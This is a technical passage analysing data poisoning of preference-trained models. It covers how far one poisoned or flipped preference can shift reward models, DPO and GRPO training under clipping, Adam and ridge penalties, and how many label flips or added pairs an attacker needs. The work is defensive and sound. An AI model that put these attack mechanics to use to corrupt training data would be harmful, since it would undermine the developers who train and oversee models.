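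An attacker with several examples can move a parameter by more than 3.2 times the learning rate in one step. Miahi and Belilovsky show that the maximum over all gradient histories is about 7.3 times the learning rate, higher than the upper bound of 3.2 that Kingma and Ba give. They reach 6.6 with a long run of near-zero gradients followed by twelve large equal ones.

The choice of β₂ makes a large difference. Miahi and Belilovsky list several major language models that trained with β₂ = 0.95, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. At that setting, the maximum for one step is about 1.2 learning rates. A single poisoned gradient moves an untouched parameter by about 0.45 learning rates immediately and 5.8 in total, compared with 3.2 and 32 at β₂ = 0.999, which is still Hugging Face's default.

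Raising ε would also help. The total movement on untouched parameters is at most ηC/(Bε), a bound that again depends on C and B. It is far too loose to be useful at ε = 10⁻⁸, but a much larger ε would remove part of the scaling that makes Adam attractive.

### What counts as one example?

The cap applies to whatever the code clips as a unit. If it clips each token's gradient and sums the results, a response of 500 tokens can contribute up to 500C, so an attacker gains influence by writing longer responses. If it clips the two responses of a preference pair separately, the pair can contribute up to 2C. For reward models and DPO, the natural unit is the whole pair, because the loss depends on both responses.

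Even a pair can be too small a unit to clip. An annotator who ranks nine responses to one prompt produces 36 pairs, so one corrupted ranking gets 36 separate allowances. An annotator who labels many prompts also gets many allowances. If a batch of 64 pairs comes from eight annotators, one of whom supplied 32, per-pair clipping lets that annotator control up to half of the total allowance. Averaging each annotator's gradients, clipping the result and then averaging over annotators reduces that share to an eighth. Per-annotator clipping requires reliable records of who labelled what, and someone with several accounts can still get several shares.

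In reinforcement learning, a prompt and all its sampled answers may have to count as one example. Miahi and Belilovsky use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so training encourages the first two. If an attacker changes the last reward from 0 to 10, the advantages become −0.49, −0.49, −0.74 and 1.72, and training discourages the two good answers.

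One false reward has changed the gradients of all four answers in the group. Clipping each answer's gradient to norm C would allow a total change of up to 8C, while clipping the group's combined gradient limits it to 2C. But a batch contains fewer groups than answers, so each group gets a larger share of the step than a single answer would.

### The radius has to be small enough to act

Clipping has no effect if the radius C is larger than the length of every gradient. In the linear reward model with feature vectors of length at most 1, no gradient is longer than 2, so clipping at C = 2 or above never changes a step. DPO gradients include a factor of β, so with β = 0.1, clipping at C = 1 has an effect only if the gradient of the gap between the two log-ratios is longer than 10. A radius that works for a reward model could easily be too large for DPO on the same data.

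A clipping radius C below every gradient's length isn't much better under plain gradient descent. Every example contributes a vector of length C, so halving C just halves the step. If an engineer doubles the learning rate η to make up for the slower training, the bound returns to its old value, because it depends on η and C only through their product.

Useful values of C lie in between, where clipping shortens the poisoned gradient but few of the honest ones. In the example with 63 honest gradients, lowering C from 1 to 0.1 would cut the poisoned example's contribution to 0.0016, the same as each honest example's, without shortening any honest gradient.

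## How far can one example move the parameters over a whole run?

Suppose an engineer trains the same model twice. Both runs start from the same parameters, use the same batches in the same order and clip each example's gradient at C. The two datasets differ in one example, which is clean in the first and poisoned in the second. The two models are identical until that example comes up. After that, their parameters differ, so the other examples can produce different gradients in each run. This can keep widening the gap between the models, even at steps where the poisoned example is absent.

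Let θ_t and θ′_t be the parameters of the two runs after t steps of plain gradient descent, and let δ_t be the distance between them. Write L for the parameter constant $L_\theta$ of the gradients. If every example in the batch is the same in both runs, the triangle inequality gives

$$\delta_{t+1} \;\le\; \delta_t + \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i}\big\|\text{clip}_C(g_i(\theta_t))-\text{clip}_C(g_i(\theta'_t))\big\| \;\le\; (1+\eta L)\,\delta_t$$

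The second inequality depends on clipping not increasing the Lipschitz constant L. If clipping could double L, as rescaling can in the max norm, the growth term would be 2ηL, and a gap that could otherwise grow 20-fold over a run could grow 400-fold.

When the batch contains the example that differs, its two clipped gradients are at most 2C apart, which adds the single-step limit from before:

$$\delta_{t+1} \;\le\; (1+\eta L)\,\delta_t + \frac{2\eta C}{B}$$

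*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) used a recurrence of this kind to explain why models trained by gradient descent do well on data they haven't seen. It proved that they do, on average, if replacing any one training example barely changes the model's losses, a property called uniform stability. The algebra doesn't require the replacement to be an honest example, so it also covers a poisoned one.

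### When steps never push two models apart

In the best case the growth factor is 1 instead of 1 + ηL. The gap then changes only when the poisoned example appears, and after E appearances

$$\delta_T \;\le\; \frac{2\eta C E}{B}$$

With η = 0.00001, C = 1, B = 64 and E = 3, this is about 0.00000094.

Hardt and colleagues prove that steps are non-expansive if the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, and the learning rate is at most 2/L. Their limit is an average over random orderings of the data, but a defender needs one that holds for every ordering. *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives one. If each pass goes through the whole dataset once, every example appears exactly once per pass whatever the order, so the same formula holds in the worst case.

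Some training code instead draws examples at random with replacement, so the poisoned example may never come up. If it doesn't, the two runs end with identical parameters, as *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) notes in its analysis of clipped training. The chance of this is about $e^{-E}$, where E is now the expected number of appearances, which gives 37% when E is 1 and 5% when E is 3.

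### When only L is known

Neural network losses are not convex. If L is all that anyone knows about them, each appearance of the poisoned example adds 2ηC/B, and every later step can multiply what is already there by 1 + ηL. Since (1 + ηL)^T is at most exp(ηLT),

$$\delta_T \;\le\; \frac{2\eta C E}{B}\,e^{\eta L T}$$

The extra factor is 20 when ηLT = 3 and about 10¹³ when ηLT = 30. With 64,000 preference pairs and the settings above, T is 3,000, so these cases correspond to L = 100 and L = 1,000.

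This growth can happen. For example, the loss −Lx²/2 curves downwards everywhere and has gradient −Lx, so each unclipped step multiplies the distance between two models by exactly 1 + ηL.

The exponential formula overstates the gap when L is large, because clipping also limits how fast the gap can grow. Two clipped gradients differ by at most 2C, so once the gap reaches 2C/L, it grows by at most 2ηC per step. With L = 1,000, a gap that starts at the first step takes about 880 steps to reach 2C/L, which is 0.002 here. It then grows at most linearly and ends at about 0.044, whereas the exponential formula gives ten million.

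Whatever the value of L, neither run can move the parameters more than ηCT, here 0.03, from their starting point, so the two runs can't end more than 0.06 apart.

| What is known about the steps | Largest possible gap after 3,000 steps |
|---|---|
| They never push two models apart | 0.00000094 |
| L = 100 | 0.000019 |
| L = 1,000 | 0.044 |
| Nothing, except that C = 1 | 0.06 |

The dataset has 64,000 pairs, and the last figure is 64,000 times the first. The same limit would apply if the attacker had replaced every pair. In general, the exponential formula gives a lower limit for one poisoned example than for a wholly poisoned dataset only while ηLT is below the natural logarithm of N, which is about 11 here.

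If the learning rate falls during the run, the exponent contains the sum of the learning rates instead of ηT, so linear decay to zero halves it. Hardt and colleagues study a steeper schedule, in which the learning rate at step t is at most c/t. A gap that exists at step t₀ can then grow by a factor of at most $(T/t_0)^{cL}$, which is tenfold between steps 300 and 3,000 if cL = 1. They also use the fact that, in a random order, the example that differs probably doesn't appear until the learning rate has already fallen. An attacker who can influence the order of the data could remove this protection by placing the example early.

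### Clipping can make convex training less stable

Hardt and colleagues note that any gradient clipping rule caps the gradient length that appears in their bounds. This is correct, but their bound for convex losses also requires the steps to be non-expansive, and clipping can make them expansive.

The convex function f(x, y) = (x² + 9y²)/2 has gradient (x, 9y) and L = 9, so a learning rate of 0.2 is within the limit of 2/L = 2/9. Two models at (9, 1) and (10, 1.5) start 1.118 apart.

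| | First model | Second model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (9, 1) | (10, 1.5) | 1.118 |
| After an unclipped step | (7.2, −0.8) | (8, −1.2) | 0.894 |
| After a step clipped at C = 1 | (8.859, 0.859) | (9.881, 1.339) | 1.130 |

Clipping necessarily brings these two gradients closer together, from 4.6 apart to 0.15, but it also changes the direction of their difference. Before clipping, the second model has the larger gradient in both coordinates, so it moves back further in both and the models approach each other. Its y entry is especially large and takes up most of the length that clipping allows. Its clipped x entry is therefore only 0.60, against 0.71 for the first model, so the second model now moves back more slowly in x even though it is further out.

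A smaller learning rate would not fix this. A step can bring two models closer only if the difference between their gradients has a positive inner product with the difference between their parameters. Gradients are called monotone if this inner product is never negative for any two models, as is true for any convex function. In the example, the inner product is 3.25 before clipping and −0.06 after it, so a clipped step of any size pushes the models apart.

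*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2024) gives a similar counterexample and shows that the problem persists even when the distance between the two models is large compared with the clipping radius. In one instance with radius 1, the models start 4 apart. They are still 4 apart after an unclipped step, but 4.47 apart after a clipped step.

Training can still work despite this. In the table, the clipped step moves both models closer to the minimum at (0, 0). *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) proves that, with suitable learning rates, this distance never increases if the losses are convex and all the examples share a minimum. But a bound on one example's influence needs the two models to get closer to each other, which is a stronger property than each getting closer to the same minimum.

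How much stability is lost depends on how often gradients are clipped. For convex losses with η at most 2/L, an honest example can widen the gap between the two runs only if its gradient is clipped in at least one of them, and then only in proportion to its share of the batch. If clipping affects a fraction p of the honest gradients, the exponent falls from ηLT to about pηLT. With p = 1%, an exponent of 30 becomes 0.3, and the factor drops from 10¹³ to 1.35. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* uses this in an algorithm that processes one example at a time and halts after clipping too many gradients. Under the paper's conditions, the gap stays below 6ηC, three times what the replaced example can contribute directly. So a radius that clips few honest gradients is better for both stability and learning, although a smaller radius always reduces the replaced example's direct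 contribution.

### Why linear reward models escape

In a linear reward model, an example's Bradley-Terry gradient is d, the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' features, multiplied by a number between −1 and 0. Training changes the number but not d, so the gradient always lies along the same line, and clipping can only cap the size of that number.

Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, show that clipping such a gradient is the same as training on a different convex loss. The new loss agrees with the old one wherever the gradient is short enough, and continues as a straight line where it isn't. Statisticians call this change Huberisation. For example, if d has length 2 and C = 1, clipping begins exactly where the model ranks the pair against its label. With Δ as the score gap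 in favour of the labelled choice, the loss becomes

$$\ell(\Delta) = \begin{cases}\log(1+e^{-\Delta}) & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0\\[2pt] \log 2 - \Delta/2 & \text{if } \Delta < 0\end{cases}$$

This function is still convex, and the Lipschitz constant L of its gradient is no larger than before. Steps therefore remain non-expansive for learning rates up to the same maximum, and the limit of 2ηCE/B holds however many gradients are clipped. If feature vectors have length at most 1, L is at most 1, so any learning rate up to 2 meets the condition. The result also covers a reward model built on a language model, provided training changes only the final linear layer. It covers DPO with a log-linear policy too, because the gradient of each pair again lies along one fixed vector.

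The exception holds only with per-example clipping. The function f above is the average of two linear-model losses, x² and 9y², and clipping their average gradient pushed the two models apart. Clipping the two gradients separately at C = 1 and then averaging them gives both models the same step, so the distance between them stays at 1.118. Clipping the batch gradient, as is usual, can therefore remove both the division by B and the guarantee that steps are non-expansive, even for a linear model.

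The argument that clipped steps don't expand also needs a loss that depends on a single number. Song and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, the clipped gradients of ordinary logistic regression are not the gradients of any function. A language model's output layer chooses among thousands of tokens, so the argument doesn't apply to ordinary next-token training, even if only that layer changes. This doesn't prove that the steps do expand.

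### What a ridge penalty adds

The limit of 2ηCE/B still grows with every pass over the data. A ridge penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖²/2 to the loss and so pulls the parameters towards zero, can stop this growth. It has to sit outside the clip, so that the step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\Big(\lambda\theta_t + \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \text{clip}_C(g_i(\theta_t))\Big)$$

Suppose both runs continue until they settle. Let G(θ) be the average of the clipped gradients over the honest dataset and G′(θ) the average over the poisoned one. At the end of the honest run, λθ + G(θ) = 0, and at the end of the poisoned run, λθ′ + G′(θ′) = 0. Subtracting one from the other gives

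$$\lambda(\theta-\theta') + G(\theta)-G(\theta') \;=\; G'(\theta')-G(\theta')$$

The right-hand side has length at most 2C/N, because only one of the N gradients differs. Now take the inner product of both sides with θ − θ′. If the clipped field G is monotone, its term on the left is not negative, which leaves λ‖θ − θ′‖² ≤ (2C/N)‖θ − θ′‖, and so

$$\|\theta-\theta'\| \;\le\; \frac{2C}{N\lambda}$$

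The limit no longer depends on the number of passes. Wu and colleagues obtain a limit of the same form for runs that stop after any number of passes, if the learning rate falls roughly as 1/(λt).

Linear reward models satisfy the monotonicity condition, by the argument about Huberised losses. Convex models in general may violate it when gradients are clipped, and the function f is an example. Putting the penalty inside the clip would cause a separate problem, because clipping would then weaken the penalty's pull towards zero, along with the rest of the gradient, whenever the total norm exceeded the threshold.

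The new limit does not improve on the earlier one for short fine-tuning runs. With C = 1, λ = 0.01 and 64,000 pairs, the new limit is 0.003, far above the earlier limit of 0.00000094. The new limit is smaller only when ηλT exceeds 1, which takes ten million steps at η = 0.00001. A small linear model trained at η = 0.1 reaches that point in a thousand steps.

Without monotonicity, a penalty limits gaps much less. Hardt and colleagues show that it lowers the growth factor from 1 + ηL to 1 + η(L − λ), so it guarantees that gaps shrink only if λ is greater than L. With L = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, the penalty lowers the exponent from 30 to 29.9997.

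Yang and colleagues bound the gap for log-linear DPO at every training length by assuming that both runs stay within a fixed distance of the reference parameters, so they don't require a penalty. Within that distance, the loss has some minimum curvature in the directions that training uses. This minimum replaces λ, though Yang and colleagues warn that it can be very small.

### What is missing for neural networks

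A network with ReLU units may have no finite L, because two models on either side of a jump in its gradient get different gradients however close they are. For example, the gradient of |θ| is −1 below zero and 1 above. If two models start at −0.0001 and 0.0001, one step with η = 0.01 moves them to 0.0099 and −0.0099, and the gap between them grows 99-fold. Clipping at C = 1 doesn't change either step. The only limit left for such networks is 2ηCT, which is the same for one poisoned example as for 64,000.

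Smooth networks can also lack a single finite L, because the curvature may rise without limit as the gradient gets longer. Clipping does help in this case. Recent theory, including *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex $(L_0,L_1)$-Smooth Functions* (2025), uses two constants and usually assumes that the curvature is at most L₀ + L₁‖g‖ where the gradient is g. Clipping scales down long gradients and scales sideways changes in them by the same factor, so the clipped gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most L₀ + L₁C. For example, the loss $e^x$ has gradient $e^x$, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, but clipping it at C gives it a constant of C. The recurrence can then use the clipped gradient's constant, so a smaller clipping radius slows the growth of the gap as well as reducing the direct contribution.

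An engineer still has to find L₀ and L₁, or L, for an actual reward model or policy. Measuring the curvature at points along one training run gives only a lower estimate, because the recurrence needs a value that holds between the two runs at every step. The poisoned run may also pass through regions that the honest run never reached. With the settings above, ηT is 0.03, so the exponential formula stays within a factor of 20 of the best case only if L is at most 100.

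These limits all assume plain gradient descent, so a run with Adam needs a different analysis even when L is known. One alternative, used by Sosnin and colleagues, is to track the range of values each parameter could reach during training. This method needs clipping if the attacker can add arbitrary examples.

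## What can one flipped preference do to a linear reward model and its policy?

For a linear reward model, we can work out how one flipped label affects the probabilities of the policy's answers. As before, the model is r(x, y) = ⟨θ, ψ(x, y)⟩, with feature vectors ψ of length at most 1.

### A flip adds a fixed vector to the gradient

Let d again be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, a vector of length at most 2. Let z = ⟨θ, d⟩ be the score gap in favour of the honest choice. The Bradley-Terry gradient is −(1 − σ(z))d with the honest label. A flip replaces d with −d and z with −z, which turns the gradient into σ(z)d. The difference between the two is

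$$\sigma(z)\,d + \big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,d = d$$

Flipping the preference adds d to the gradient, whatever the model's parameters are. For the summary pair from earlier, with its two-point gap, the gradient changes from −0.12d to 0.88d. For a pair on which the model has no preference, it changes from −0.5d to 0.5d.

DPO behaves the same way if the policy is log-linear, meaning that π(y | x) is proportional to exp⟨θ, ψ(x, y)⟩. The normalising terms cancel between two responses to the same prompt, so if the reference policy has the same form with parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the gap between the two log-ratios is ⟨θ − $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, d⟩. With z equal to β times that gap, the gradient is −β(1 − σ(z))d, and flipping the label adds βd to it. Yang and colleagues prove this and base their analysis of label-flip attacks on it.

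Flipping a label shifts the gradient of the loss by the same amount at every parameter value. Since log(1 + e^z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) + z, the flip adds exactly z to the pair's loss, and z is linear in the parameters. The flip therefore leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged. The shift doesn't shrink as the flipped label becomes less plausible, whereas it would under a loss whose gradient vanishes on extreme examples.

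In a neural network, the same subtraction gives β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. That difference depends on the current parameters, so the shift changes during training.

### Clipping may never act on the flip

The vector βd has length at most 2β. At β = 0.1, no DPO gradient in this model can be longer than 0.2, whether or not the label is flipped, so clipping at radius 1 has no effect before or after averaging.

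A smaller radius would clip gradients, but a gradient's length is a poor sign that its label was flipped. The honest and flipped gradients for a pair point in opposite directions. DPO normally starts from the reference policy, where z = 0 and the two gradients have the same length. Later, the flipped gradient is longer on pairs that the policy has learned, but an honest label on a pair that the policy gets wrong produces an equally long gradient.

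Suppose β‖d‖ = 0.2 and per-example clipping has radius 0.05. At the start, the honest and flipped gradients both have length 0.1. Clipping halves both, which reduces the flip's effect from 0.2 to 0.1 but would also halve the honest pair's influence. If training on other data has raised the policy's probability for the honest label to 0.95, the honest gradient has length 0.01 and the flipped one 0.19. Clipping then doesn't change the honest gradient but cuts the flipped one to 0.05, which reduces the flip's effect from 0.2 to 0.06. So per-example clipping works best on flips that contradict what the policy has already learned from other pairs.

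### How many flips does it take to reach a chosen policy?

Suppose an attacker wants training to end at particular parameters θ†. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, summed over the dataset and including any ridge penalty. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so the shifts from all the flips must add up to −g†. Each shift has length at most 2β, which gives Yang and colleagues their lower bound:

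$$\text{number of flips} \;\ge\; \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

If the attacker accepts a leftover gradient of length ε, the numerator becomes ‖g†‖ − ε. For example, with 10,000 pairs, β = 0.1 and an average clean gradient of length 0.01 at the target, the summed gradient has length 100. The attacker then needs at least 500 flips, or 5% of the labels. A single flip can only reach targets where the summed gradient has length 0.2 or less.

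For a given target policy, β largely cancels out of the formula, because the DPO gradients in g† carry a factor of β, as a flip does. Only the ridge penalty's part of g† grows relative to a flip when β is smaller. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller β may make more flips necessary, but this applies to a fixed g†, and g† changes with β.

The lower bound allows for the worst case, in which all the shifts point the same way. Yang and colleagues also give two certificates that take the directions into account. Put the shift from every possible flip into a matrix V, one column per pair. The spectral norm ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector. A choice of K flips corresponds to a vector with K ones, whose length is √K, so the flips can move the gradient by at most √K‖V‖. The other certificate uses the length B of the longest column and the coherence μ, which is the largest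 absolute cosine between any two columns:

$$\Big\|\sum_{i \in \text{flips}} v_i\Big\|^2 \;\le\; B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

If ‖g†‖ − ε exceeds either limit, no choice of K flips can bring the gradient at θ† to within ε of zero.

The coherence certificate helps less when the pairs are more similar. Yang and colleagues measured the coherence of pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of comparisons between Reddit comments. It was 0.807 for a random set of 401 pairs and 0.263 for a set of the same size that they selected for low coherence. For ten flips, the certificate limits the total shift to 9.1B on the random set, which is 9% below the 10B limit that ignores direction, and to 5.8B on the low-coherence set.

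Each certificate covers one target, but an attacker who only wants to make the policy worse may not have a specific target. Computing g† requires the clean labels, so someone who has only a possibly poisoned dataset can't calculate it exactly. An attack may not exist even when the certificate fails.

### Flips on real preference data

Yang and colleagues also trained on pairs from this dataset. They used a frozen language model, DistilBERT, to turn each prompt and response into 768 numbers, and trained a log-linear DPO policy on those numbers. They then took 50 pairs, picked seven at random, and set the attack's target to what flipping those seven would produce. Given this target, two search methods each found exactly those seven pairs.

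Retraining on the 50 pairs with those flips gave a policy 0.224 away from the policy trained on the clean labels. This distance is the sum of absolute differences in probability, so it can't exceed 2 for a single prompt. Policies trained on the flips the searches found were only about 0.012 from the target policy.

Unlike in the small-β case above, the attacker in these runs flipped 14% of the labels, and β was 1. The longest shift was 3.47, which exceeds 2β = 2, so some feature vectors lay outside the unit ball. Clipping them at radius 1 would have enforced the limit of 2. The target was also reachable by construction, so the experiment shows that an attacker can work out which labels to flip, but not that seven flips are enough to reach a target the attacker chooses.

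The 0.012 figure barely changed in runs where a search found few of the right flips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, where different sets of flips can lead to similar policies. If so, an attacker may not need to find the exact set.

Their later work on robust DPO used 160,000 training pairs, again with β = 1. Yang and colleagues flipped the 48,000 labels with the largest possible shifts. Ordinary DPO then ended at a KL divergence of 0.155 from the clean policy, measured over sets of 100 candidate answers. (Their Trim-K defence removes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts before training.)

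### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

An attacker who can add new pairs can choose the texts as well as the label. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker can write a pair with any feature difference, and ask how many pairs it takes to produce a target policy.

The logistic loss itself limits what each added pair can do. Suppose the attacker wants the reward model's parameters to end at ω†, and the clean data pull them back towards zero. An added pair that the target model scores with a gap of x resists this pull by

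$$\frac{x}{1+e^{x}}$$

measured as the inner product of its pull with ω†. This is never more than about 0.28, which it reaches at x ≈ 1.28. If the gap is small, the pair has little leverage, and if it is large, the model already satisfies the label and the gradient is close to zero. More extreme pairs are therefore no help to the attacker, who has to add more copies instead.

Nika and colleagues prove that it is enough to add a number of copies proportional to the size of the clean dataset. With 10,000 clean pairs, a target of length 1 and a negligible ridge penalty, one of their formulas gives about 72,000 added pairs, more than seven times the number of clean pairs.

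The theorems in this work show that a number of pairs that grows linearly with the dataset is enough for the attack. Yang and colleagues cite the work as showing that the attacker needs that many, but a cleverer attack might use fewer. Nika and colleagues do prove a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts the size of the clean dataset and can be negative. With 10,000 clean pairs and a ridge penalty of 0.01 on the average loss, the bound is positive only if the target parameters are more than about 5.3 away from the reference parameters. At that distance, the odds between two responses can differ from the reference policy's odds by a factor of up to about 40,000.

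### From one flip to every reward

Suppose we train the linear reward model to convergence twice, once with honest labels and once with one label flipped. Both runs minimise the average loss over N pairs plus a ridge penalty of λ‖θ‖²/2. The flip shifts the average gradient by d/N, whose length is at most 2/N. The two sets of parameters are therefore at most 2/(Nλ) apart, by the ridge argument from the previous section.

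Since every feature vector has length at most 1, no response's reward can change by more than the parameters do. Write Δ for this largest change in any reward (and no longer for the score gap, as in earlier sections):

$$|r'(x,y)-r(x,y)| \;\le\; \|\theta'-\theta\| \;\le\; \frac{2}{N\lambda} = \Delta$$

With N = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, Δ is 0.02. The limit applies to every prompt and response, including those not in the training data.

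### From rewards to the policy

The optimal policy under a KL penalty is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. If no reward changes by more than Δ, the exponential changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/β), up or down. Z(x) is a weighted average of such exponentials, so it can't change by more than the same factor. In the worst case one rises while the other falls, which gives

$$e^{-2\Delta/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi'(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{2\Delta/\beta}$$

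Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove the same limit in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*. They observe that the optimal policy is a version of the exponential mechanism, a standard differential privacy tool that picks each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its score.

The limit on the KL divergence takes a few more lines. Fix a prompt and let s(y) be the change in reward divided by β, which lies between −Δ/β and Δ/β. The new policy is the old one multiplied by e^s and rescaled, so

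$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{s}\big] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[s]$$

Define Λ(t) as log E_π[e^(ts)]. Then Λ(0) = 0, and its slope at zero is E_π[s], so the divergence equals Λ(1) − Λ(0) − Λ′(0). By Taylor's formula, this is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\Lambda''(t)\,dt$$

The second derivative Λ″(t) is the variance of s under a reweighted version of π. A quantity that always lies within Δ/β of zero has variance at most (Δ/β)², and the integral of 1 − t is one half. Therefore

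$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') \;\le\; \frac{\Delta^2}{2\beta^2}$$

Swapping the two reward functions gives the same limit for the divergence in the other direction.

With N = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the ridge penalty decides whether these limits are useful:

| Ridge penalty λ | Largest reward change Δ | Largest factor on a probability | Limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 1.08 | 0.0008 |
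| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | about 3,000 | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | exp(80) | 800 |

At λ = 0.01, a response with a probability of 1% can rise to about 2.2%. The largest possible move in percentage points is from 40% to 60%, which occurs when that response's reward rises by 0.02 and all the others fall by 0.02. The KL divergence is then 0.079, just under the limit of 0.08. At λ = 0.0001 the limits are useless, because a factor of exp(80), about 10³⁵, allows almost any change in behaviour.

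The factor of 2.2 applies to a single answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the exponents add over several answers, so the probability of a particular set of ten answers can change by a factor of exp(8), about 3,000. But the expected number of bad answers among ten still grows by a factor of at most 2.2.

The limits also assume that training finds the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective. If each trained policy's probabilities are within a factor of 1.1 of the optimal ones, the overall factor is multiplied by 1.1², or 1.21. Nobody can realistically check that the probabilities are this close for every possible response from a language model.

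### What a useful ridge penalty costs

The calculation counts only the ridge penalty as a limit on how far the parameters can move, but the other pairs limit it too. Zhang and colleagues use this effect in a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover each direction of feature space. How much the other pairs help depends strongly on the number of features.

Suppose the 10,000 feature differences all have length 2 and are spread evenly over m directions. Suppose also that θ has length at most 1 in both runs, so no score gap exceeds 2. Then the data add a curvature of at least 0.42/m to λ in every direction. With λ = 0.0001, the useless factor of exp(80) falls to about 1.2 if m = 10, but only to about 240,000 if m = 768, as in the DistilBERT experiment.

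Raising λ to 0.01 would fix the guarantee for 768 features, but it would also shrink the learned rewards to roughly a ninth of what they would otherwise be. Near θ = 0 the data's curvature in each direction is 1/m, or about 0.0013, so the penalty would dominate. An engineer could lower β to compensate, but this would undo much of the improvement because the limits depend on Δ/β.

### What clipping contributes to the chain

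Clipping features at radius 1 limits the flip's shift to 2 and ensures that rewards change no more than the parameters do.

Clipping the reward model's per-example gradients changes the largest shift from 2 to 2C, so it tightens the worst case only if C is below 1. At C = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, Δ falls to 0.002 and the factor to 1.08. The ridge argument still holds because the clipped gradients of a linear reward model are the gradients of another convex loss. But for a pair whose feature difference has length 2, this clip shortens the gradient whenever the model gives the label a probability below 95%, so it would shorten most gradients from unpoisoned examples early in training.

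Clipping the scores themselves to the range from −1 to 1 adds almost no protection at this β, because two scores in that range can differ by 2, which again allows a factor of exp(80).

In DPO, a small β weakens the flip's gradient, whereas in the two-stage method it magnifies the effect of a reward error. These facts are consistent because, in the log-linear case, β(θ − $\theta_{\text{ref}}$) corresponds to the reward model's parameters. The DPO loss is then the Bradley-Terry loss, and the DPO policy is exactly the KL-regularised optimum for that reward. If both methods penalise the reward equally, they produce the same policy and have the same limits. To match a ridge penalty of λ on the reward model, DPO needs a penalty of β²λ on θ − $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, which is 400 times smaller than λ at β = 0.05. A clip at radius C in DPO corresponds to a clip at C/β on the reward model.

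### Why always taking the top answer has no such bound

Suppose the reward model gives the accurate summary from earlier a score of 1.00 and the summary with the invented quotation 0.99. If these are the only two responses and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the KL-regularised policy with β = 0.05 picks the accurate one 55% of the time. One flipped label elsewhere in the data could, at worst, change the scores to 0.98 and 1.01, and the policy would then pick the accurate summary 35% of the time. A policy that always takes the top-scored answer would switch from the accurate summary to the one with the invented quotation.

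No multiple of Δ limits that jump, because an even smaller change in the rewards could cause it if the scores were closer. The limits above also fail as β goes to zero, because exp(2Δ/β) grows without bound. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that if two or more answers tie for the top score, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can switch the choice. Even if the policy splits the probability evenly between m tied answers, a tiny advantage for one moves (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is half for two answers and 90% for ten. Xu argues that near-ties are common when language models train on reasoning problems, because many solutions can earn the same reward.

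Leaderboards have the same weakness. *Chatbot Arena*, for example, ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines the effect of removing a small fraction of the votes, such as 1%, and finds that removing a handful can be enough to change the top of the ranking.

A policy that always picks the highest-scored answer won't change its choice on prompts where the best answer leads by more than 2Δ, because the flip can't close that gap. On other prompts it may switch, but only to an answer whose clean score is within 2Δ of the best. The policy therefore loses almost nothing as measured by the clean reward model, but in the example that model gives nearly the same score to an accurate summary and one with an invented quotation. Xu proves that adding a reward for randomness,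 called entropy regularisation, makes the policy change smoothly with the rewards again, though the policy then sometimes chooses lower-scored answers.

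## How much can a small parameter change alter a neural network's behaviour?

In the linear reward model, no reward can change by more than the parameters do. Neural networks don't have this property. Let S be the fastest rate at which any response's score can change as the parameters move. Then

$$|r(x,y;\theta')-r(x,y;\theta)| \;\le\; S\,\|\theta'-\theta\|$$

A limit on parameter change therefore limits the change in behaviour only if S, the Lipschitz constant of the score in the parameters, is also bounded. ($L_\theta$ was the Lipschitz constant of the gradient.) In the linear model S is at most 1, but in a deep network it can be very large.

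### How layers multiply a change

Take a reward model with two layers, r(x) = ⟨a, ReLU(Wx)⟩, and inputs x of length at most 1. Write ‖W‖ for the spectral norm of the matrix W, the most it can stretch a vector. Now change W to W′ and a to a′. Adding and subtracting ⟨a′, ReLU(Wx)⟩ splits the change in the score into two parts:

$$r'-r = \langle a',\,\text{ReLU}(W'x)-\text{ReLU}(Wx)\rangle + \langle a'-a,\,\text{ReLU}(Wx)\rangle$$

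ReLU is non-expansive and never lengthens a vector, so

$$|r'-r| \;\le\; \|a'\|\,\|W'-W\| + \|a'-a\|\,\|W\|$$

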